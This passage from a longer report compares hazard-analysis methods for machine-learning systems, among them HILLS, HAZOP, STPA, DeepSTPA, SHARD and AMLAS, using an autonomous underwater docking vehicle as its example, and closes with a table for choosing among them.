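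A single fault that disables both the camera and the backup is worse. If a power failure did this once in 100,000 encounters, and the vehicle then drifted too close to an asset, these failures alone would occur at ten times the target rate. No value of X would help, because even a perfect classifier can't recognise a pipe without power.

Engineers can put a shared cause into a fault tree as a separate event. For nuclear plants, Idaho National Laboratory (2024) developed a fault-tree framework that assesses such common-cause failures in highly redundant digital safety systems and helps designers decide where to use redundancy or diversity. Bayesian networks can also represent a shared cause, as a parent of both failures, so they could be more useful for this than for the fragment in the HILLS paper.

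Somebody has to notice the shared cause first, though, and the lifecycle level of HILLS could improve the fault tree by helping with this. Suppose the acoustic backup also used a trained network, and the same person had mislabelled the same type of object in both sets of training data. A diagram of the vehicle would show separate sensors and separate networks, so the team would discover the connection only by asking who labelled the data.

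### Why there was no target for the whole vehicle

The one-in-a-million rate in the example is invented because Dong and colleagues had no real one to use. Their method needs a tolerable probability for the top event, and they thought the most promising way to set it was to compare the vehicle with the human divers and remote operators who already inspect underwater assets. Studies of self-driving cars similarly use deaths per mile among human drivers as a benchmark. Dong and colleagues lacked historical statistics on how well divers and operators perform, and they urged manufacturers, operators and users to start collecting them.

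General principles of safety regulation don't specify a tolerable probability. UK law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, which depends on the cost of reducing them further. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, so applying it takes data on those systems. Zhao expected regulators or industry standards to supply the tolerable probability eventually.

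ISO has since published a standard for these vehicles, *Autonomous underwater vehicles* (2026), which includes a chapter on fault trees. According to its introduction, risk and reliability are probabilistic, but teams usually learn a vehicle's reliability on a particular mission by trial and error, and mostly assess it qualitatively. The introduction also warns that a vehicle may fail in a state that nobody has observed. A fault tree contains only the failures its makers thought of, so a vehicle could meet every target in the tree and still fail more often than calculated.

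## How strong the evidence is, and when to use another method

The 2022 paper doesn't show whether HILLS helps a team find failures it would otherwise miss. Qi and colleagues applied HILLS to one system, the docking vehicle from their own project, and published part of the results. No second team analysed the vehicle with an ordinary HAZOP for comparison. The researchers also didn't count the hazards HILLS missed or check whether two groups of analysts would produce similar tables. The example shows only that the people who designed the method can fill in its worksheets.

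An experimenter could estimate how many hazards a team missed, even without a complete list. One way is to plant faults, such as a batch of wrong labels, and see whether the team asks about them. Another is to have two teams work separately and compare their lists. In an invented example, one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team has then found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all the hazards, there are 40 in total. The teams found 36 between them, so about four hazards are on neither list. The real number missed would probably be higher than such an estimate, because a hazard that is hard for one team to spot is usually hard for the other.

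Nobody outside the original team appears to have published an analysis that uses HILLS. This is weak evidence against the method, since companies rarely publish their hazard analyses. But in February 2023, seven months after the workshop, team members Qi, Zhao and Xiaowei Huang, with others, released DeepSTPA, which builds on a different kind of hazard analysis.

### Was HILLS the first of its kind?

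Qi and colleagues write that they know of no earlier HAZOP-like analysis that is dedicated to learning-enabled systems, takes account of machine learning and keeps HAZOP's simplicity and effectiveness. Their abstract also mentions a "recent trend" of applying HAZOP-like analysis to such systems, so HILLS could at most be the first to combine all three features.

The broader idea of tracing a system's hazards back to its training data predates HILLS. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (2020), Smith, Denney and Pai proposed an analysis similar to failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways a component can fail and work out the effects on the system. The causes they consider include badly sampled training data, a poorly chosen training objective and deliberate disturbances of the input. They sort dangerous outputs into four categories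 by whether the output was accurate and whether developers could have expected it from their tests. These categories aren't guide words, so the narrow claim still holds.

One of the categories, outputs that are accurate but still dangerous, also shows a gap in HILLS. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a car correctly locates lane markings that roadworkers have replaced, and follows them into the next lane. The underwater vehicle could have a similar problem with distances. Suppose its developers count a distance estimate as accurate if it is within 20 centimetres, but the dock is so narrow that an error of more than 10 centimetres causes a collision. An error of 15 centimetres would pass the accuracy test but damage the vehicle. The printed HILLS rows mostly concern things that are wrong, missing or under attack, so they wouldn't prompt a team to look for accurate outputs that are dangerous.

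### STPA and DeepSTPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method that Nancy Leveson developed. It treats safety as a problem of control. The team studies who or what gives commands in a system, and what information those commands depend on. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe four steps, and writing the resulting safety requirements makes a fifth. For the underwater vehicle, the steps could look like this:

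1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as a damaged dock, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA a hazard is a state of the system, such as "the vehicle is too close to the dock and moving too fast".
2. It draws the control structure. An operator commands the path planner, the planner commands the thrusters, and the camera and YOLO network tell the planner where the dock is.
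3. It asks whether each command would be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, or applied for too long or too short a time. "Move forward" is unsafe if the vehicle has drifted out of line with the dock.
4. It looks for reasons why the planner might give that command anyway. For example, the latest position might be two seconds old.
5. It writes a requirement, such as "stop moving forward if the position is more than half a second old".

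This accident could happen even if the camera, network and planner all work as designed, because the current could move the vehicle before the planner gets its next update. A HAZOP team could find the problem by applying the guide word "late" to the right data link, while an STPA team finds it by asking about the timing of every command.

DeepSTPA, by the same researchers as HILLS, began with a survey of 31 papers that applied STPA to learning-enabled systems. The survey concluded that existing work lacked two things, both of which HILLS had already tried to add to HAZOP. DeepSTPA adds them to STPA by extending the control structure to cover how the model is made and by examining the functions of the network's layers. It also keeps four of the five new guide words from HILLS.

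Treating development as a control loop makes sense because developers choose data and settings, train a model, and use test results to decide what to change. The finished model then becomes part of the vehicle's own control loop, so one diagram can show how a labelling mistake reaches the thrusters. This connects the levels better than matching guide words does, but it doesn't make the layers any easier to analyse.

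The DeepSTPA paper applies the method to an autonomous emergency braking system, which stops a car when it detects an obstacle. Such a system may fail to brake for a pedestrian, brake too late, or cause a rear-end collision by braking for something that isn't there. The paper's authors rated DeepSTPA as covering more than plain STPA but taking more effort, which is unsurprising because DeepSTPA adds work to STPA. The comparison doesn't show whether finding the extra hazards was worth the effort, and it leaves out HILLS.

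In 2022, Qi and colleagues preferred HAZOP because it is easier to conduct and its results are clearer to communicate. DeepSTPA, a 2023 paper that Qi co-wrote, calls STPA "arguably more effective" for complex systems. Both views can be right, because an easier method can also find less. But the 2022 paper justified its three levels by the complexity of learning-enabled systems. If those systems are that complex, the later judgement favours STPA for the cases HILLS was designed for. Neither judgement is based on a side-by-side test of the two methods.

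### Methods that follow information

Some adaptations of HAZOP cover less than HILLS but are more precise about what they cover. Molloy and McDermid, at the University of York, examine what a perception system reports to the rest of a vehicle. They look for cases where the report is so inaccurate that a correct decision based on it would be unsafe. The decision-making software has to treat the report as true because it has nothing else to check it against.

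The team analyses one scenario at a time, because the same deviation can have different consequences in different scenarios. A car that doesn't recognise the lane markings may drift across lanes of traffic going the same way on a motorway, but into oncoming traffic on a smaller road. The team then writes requirements, which can include changes to the training data or to the network's settings.

This approach reaches some of the same questions as HILLS from the opposite direction. The team starts from a dangerous report and asks what would prevent it, so every question about training data is already tied to a hazard. However, the York tables include little about how the model is made. In the lane-keeping example, the cause that covers the network is "incorrect interpretation of camera data", and no row deals with who labelled the images.

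Molloy and McDermid also answer the objection that competent designers would catch these problems anyway. They point out that cars already on the road have such faults. This is a good argument for doing some kind of analysis, but it isn't evidence for theirs in particular, because they chose their guide words after studying those same faults. A fairer test would use failures they hadn't seen. Their first trial was on a small delivery robot in a university building.

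SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is an older adaptation of HAZOP that McDermid and others developed at York in the 1990s. The analysis team follows information through a computer-based system and applies five guide words: "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value". "Commission" means the system does something when it shouldn't.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies SHARD to a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. Some patients can't hold the position themselves, and staff can't hold them because of the radiation. The researchers worked with radiographers and a spinal injuries charity to describe the procedure in eight stages, from starting the robot to releasing the patient. They then applied SHARD's guide words to each action and decision. They used STPA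 to find mistakes that patients and radiographers might make.

Many of the hazards came from bad timing. For instance, the robot might start moving before it had confirmed the patient's posture, or a radiographer might trigger the X-ray before the patient was still. Under the original requirements, the robot had to hold the patient's posture during the X-ray. The revised requirements block the X-ray until the posture is stable, the arms have stopped and the patient is ready. None of the five words that HILLS adds concerns timing.

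Stefanakos and colleagues revised all 19 of their original requirements and added eight more. They credit 13 of these 27 changes to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. They argue that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. But they had assigned technical faults to SHARD and human errors to STPA in advance, which partly explains the different results. A SHARD team that had also been responsible for human errors might have found many of them. The researchers worked from a model of the procedure and don't present the new requirements as a guarantee of safety.

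### From a list of hazards to a safety case

A hazard analysis gives developers requirements, and they then need evidence, usually in a safety case, that they have met them. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is guidance from York on building that case for a learned component. It starts from the component's safety requirements. Molloy and McDermid designed their method to produce those requirements because they knew of no other method that did. AMLAS then covers data, training, testing and deployment, which make up much of what HILLS calls the lifecycle level. HILLS rows such as "wrong label" could help a team decide what evidence to collect about its data.

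In the talk *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, Murali (2026), a safety engineer at Thales UK, described a process for naval camera systems that aligns with AMLAS. Murali used STPA to find hazards from malfunctions, and safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) for hazards from using a system in unsuitable surroundings. SOTIF deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a camera in muddy water.

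ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard for road vehicles, requires developers to look for weaknesses in how they specify machine learning and in the data they use for it, according to Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025). Torc, a self-driving truck company, adapted FMEA to machine learning for this kind of work. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), deals specifically with AI and safety in road vehicles. A carmaker therefore has to ask about training data even if it doesn't use HILLS. These documents don't cover underwater vehicles, so their developers have more reason to want a hazard analysis that prompts them to ask about training data.

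HILLS studies the whole system before the AI component. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends the same order. It also warns that hazard analysis is very difficult when nobody has specified what the AI should do and its reasoning is opaque. The inner level of HILLS faces this problem.

The guide words are not yet standardized. In slides for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Chambers (2025) suggested "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" for a HAZOP of AI systems. The last two would add new questions to the HILLS worksheets. "Overconfidence" might lead a team to question a safeguard that works only when the vehicle is uncertain, and "drift" to ask what happens if the seabed changes after training. The slides do not necessarily reflect the regulator's policy.

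### Drafting the analysis with a language model

Language models could reduce the work that all these methods require. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) proposed that analysts ask a system such as ChatGPT questions like whether a certain condition could contribute to a certain hazard. In 2025, Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help with most of an STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails.

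The researchers began with 20 groups of people the chatbot could affect, and identified 145 possible losses. The language model then produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, and merged them into 50 with a person supervising. The researchers said they wouldn't have thought of one hazard, that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. The model also suggested 10 to 15 safeguards per hazard, but the researchers worked through safeguards for only three of the 50.

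Finding hazards therefore took little effort, and the team focused on deciding what to do about them. Hong and colleagues leave it to people to judge which hazards are serious, decide where to focus and think beyond the model's suggestions. They worry that developers without safety training will rely on the model too much and do a superficial job. They offer their work as an argument with an example, so it doesn't show how many important hazards the model missed or how well an expert team would have done. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much more capable.

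A current model might well improve a HILLS worksheet. It could draft the rows quickly, and it might point out that researchers had already broken defensive distillation. But it would have no record that one tired contractor labelled all the murky images, or that the camera and the acoustic backup share a fuse, unless somebody wrote this down and supplied it. Somebody also has to take responsibility for accepting the risks that remain. Adelard mentions generating safety cases as a possible use of AI in the nuclear industry. If the same model drafted both the hazard analysis and the safety case, a hazard missing from the first would probably be missing from the second too, so a person or a different system should check at least one of them.

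### Which method to use

The choice depends mostly on where the team expects trouble:

| Main concern | Method to start with |
|---|---|
| Hardware and data links in a single machine | HAZOP |
| Several people or controllers giving commands | STPA |
| What a learned perception system reports | The York perception method |
| A fixed procedure that people and a robot share | SHARD, with STPA for human errors |
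| Data, labelling and training | The lifecycle level of HILLS, or an FMEA for machine learning |
| Both interacting controllers and the making of the model | DeepSTPA, if the team can afford it |

STPA is a sensible starting point for the docking vehicle, because the main danger is a badly timed or misdirected movement. The team could then apply the York guide words to the YOLO network's output. For each dangerous output, such as a rock labelled as a dock, the team could go through the HILLS lifecycle nodes and ask what in the data or training might have caused it. If the vehicle needs a numerical reliability target, the team can turn the results into a fault tree.

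A team that knows HAZOP well and has never used STPA should probably stay with HAZOP for the vehicle itself. All these methods depend heavily on their users' skill, and the authors' ratings of DeepSTPA are too weak a reason to give up the team's experience with HAZOP. The team should still add the questions about data and training.
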